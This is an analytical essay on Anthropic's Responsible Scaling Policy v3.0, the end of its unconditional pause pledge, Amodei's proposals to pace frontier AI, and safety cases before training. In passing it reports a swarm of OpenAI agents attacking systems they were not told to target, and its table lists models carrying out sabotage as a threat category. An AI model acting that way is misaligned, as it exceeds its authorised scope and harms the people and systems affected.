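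Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the company's commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. Anthropic would stop scaling up its models or delay releasing them whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the pledge the same way. But Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4, and it said in 2023 that they might depend on solving open research problems, so it had in effect promised to meet a standard without knowing whether anyone could.

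Anthropic kept the basic commitment for more than two years. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". That edition also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in the same month, so a critic could suspect that it had adjusted the standard to match its abilities. The company said that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference.

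Anthropic (2026) claims several successes for the original policy. The need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to develop better filters to block dangerous requests, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and GovAI says these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the policy. But if Anthropic's account is right, it mostly supports binding standards that a company can meet, because Anthropic never had to pause.

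### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026 and ended the unconditional pledge. It separates what the company plans to do, regardless of its competitors, from what it thinks all frontier developers should do. The table summarises the policy.

| What an AI system could do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What every frontier developer should show |
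|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | That individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Apply those safeguards to more uses and advise governments on detecting the threats | That well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe |
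| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them | That its models will not do this |
| Do, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, keep full records of its AI development and get outside reviews | That state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

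Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry-wide standard for known weapons and for sabotage. It does not say this about the other two categories. It calls the industry-wide recommendations its "north star" for planning, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. In the terms used for road deaths, the recommendations are a benchmark and perhaps a distant target, while the company's own plans are achievable targets.

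Anthropic's published roadmap sets goals that should be "ambitious but achievable". The company promises to report on its progress and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to meet it. This could prevent the habit of lowering goals that Gary and colleagues warned about. But Anthropic decides for itself whether a change reflects failure or a better understanding of the risk, and version 3.0 of its policy weakened the most important commitment partly because the company doubted it could keep that commitment alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions after that by July 2026.

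Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay further development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind.

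### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: uncertainty about whether models had reached the dangerous levels, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a single company might be unable to meet.

The uncertainty was greatest for biological weapons. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for reconsidering policy, such as AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. People may also disagree about whether those triggers have been reached.

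When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution, so the uncertainty did not require a weaker standard. It complains, however, that ambiguous evidence did little to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic argues that some safeguards may be beyond a single company, citing a RAND report on protecting models from theft. RAND described its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But Anthropic's new recommendations for the whole industry ask for roughly SL4, one level lower. The RAND finding is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic could meet its own recommendations alone, although SL4 might also be very difficult.

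The argument for dropping the pledge depends on competition. The policy says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do useful research on safety. This reason would disappear without competitors, and the policy's promise to delay when Anthropic is far ahead reflects that. The reason would still apply even if everyone knew exactly how dangerous the models were, provided competitors carried on anyway.

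The reasoning resembles that of the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, who had little reason to pay for a precaution when they expected others not to. Conditional promises can help by assuring competitors that they will not be alone in showing restraint. But Anthropic's condition is demanding, because a single developer without strong safeguards releases the company from its promise to match careful competitors, just as one or two free riders were usually enough to ruin a group.

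Nobody has measured whether a pause by one careful company would make the world less safe. If Anthropic paused, it might lose influence over how others build AI, or its competitors might slow down without pressure from it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first view. It could have kept its pledge on paper by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and openly admitting the gap was surely better. Critics can still object that the standard weakens when competitors are careless, which is when protection is most needed.

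Under new checks in Version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust must both approve. These rules help outsiders see the risk the company is taking but do not limit that risk.

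### Pacing the frontier

By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was arguing that companies across the industry must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked systems they had not been told to target. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

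He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to letting the evaluators in, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hosting them takes staff time and reduces a company's privacy, but need not slow its research, so competition is a weaker excuse for refusing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said that his company would do the same. This is some evidence that one company's example can raise standards elsewhere, though so far OpenAI has only made a promise.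 In the experiments on pledge and review, being graded by others raised students' pledges more than their contributions. Evaluators inside a company could work better than such grading if they can detect broken promises early and report them publicly.

The agreement between companies is harder to achieve. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's warning that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals, and Ball notes that even sharing safety information directly could get companies into legal trouble. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the aim as making restraint verifiable and coordinated, so that it does not depend on each company's goodwill.

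Amodei wants to slow down mainly because of uncertainty about how to control the models, but competition limits how much slowing he will accept. He insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips. Anthropic included a similar condition in its own policy, promising to delay only while it had a significant lead.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the plan. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI. Their opposition makes a coordinated slowdown less feasible, but it is a soft constraint that could weaken, for instance if a serious accident frightened both governments.

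*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as accepting that the risks can never be precisely zero but could become very small. Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes broad federal rules that would override state laws.

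Thezvi considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place. If that is right, it weakens the case against pausing unilaterally, because a company that slowed down might keep much of its influence, depending on how far it fell behind.

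### Requiring a safety case before training

A stricter rule would forbid a company to continue a large training run until it had made a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Version 3.0 recommends something similar for the whole industry, calling for strong arguments from developers rather than a fixed list of precautions.

Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the company. If nobody knows whether a model would be dangerous, training has to wait, even if experts cannot agree on a probability. But somebody must decide how strong the company's safety argument has to be. Demanding near certainty turns the rule into a zero-risk standard and may stop all frontier training, while accepting any plausible document lets every company pass. Anthropic recognises that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer third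 parties to judge the arguments of all relevant developers.

A well-written safety case can also hide how little people understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that companies increasingly make safety decisions under time pressure and use AI to write the supporting documents. They propose that the decision-maker also state what she understands, what she does not, and whether the gaps matter, so that others can challenge her. They applied the method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, but have not yet used their tests on real decision-makers.

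Barrett and colleagues also found that people can measure a system directly when uncertainty is low, but may have to rely on theoretical arguments when it is very high. A judge would then have to approve or stop a training run based on a theory that no experiment had tested. Requiring safety cases for smaller increases in capability could help, because each model would be more like the last, though a dangerous ability might still appear between steps.

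A company that adopted this rule alone would face the same competitive pressure that led Anthropic to give up its pause pledge. A national law would remove that pressure between companies in the same country, leaving them to argue about the cost of the rule and the strength of the evidence. The law would not bind developers abroad, and legislators would have to decide whether to keep the rule if a foreign company not subject to such a rule was catching up.
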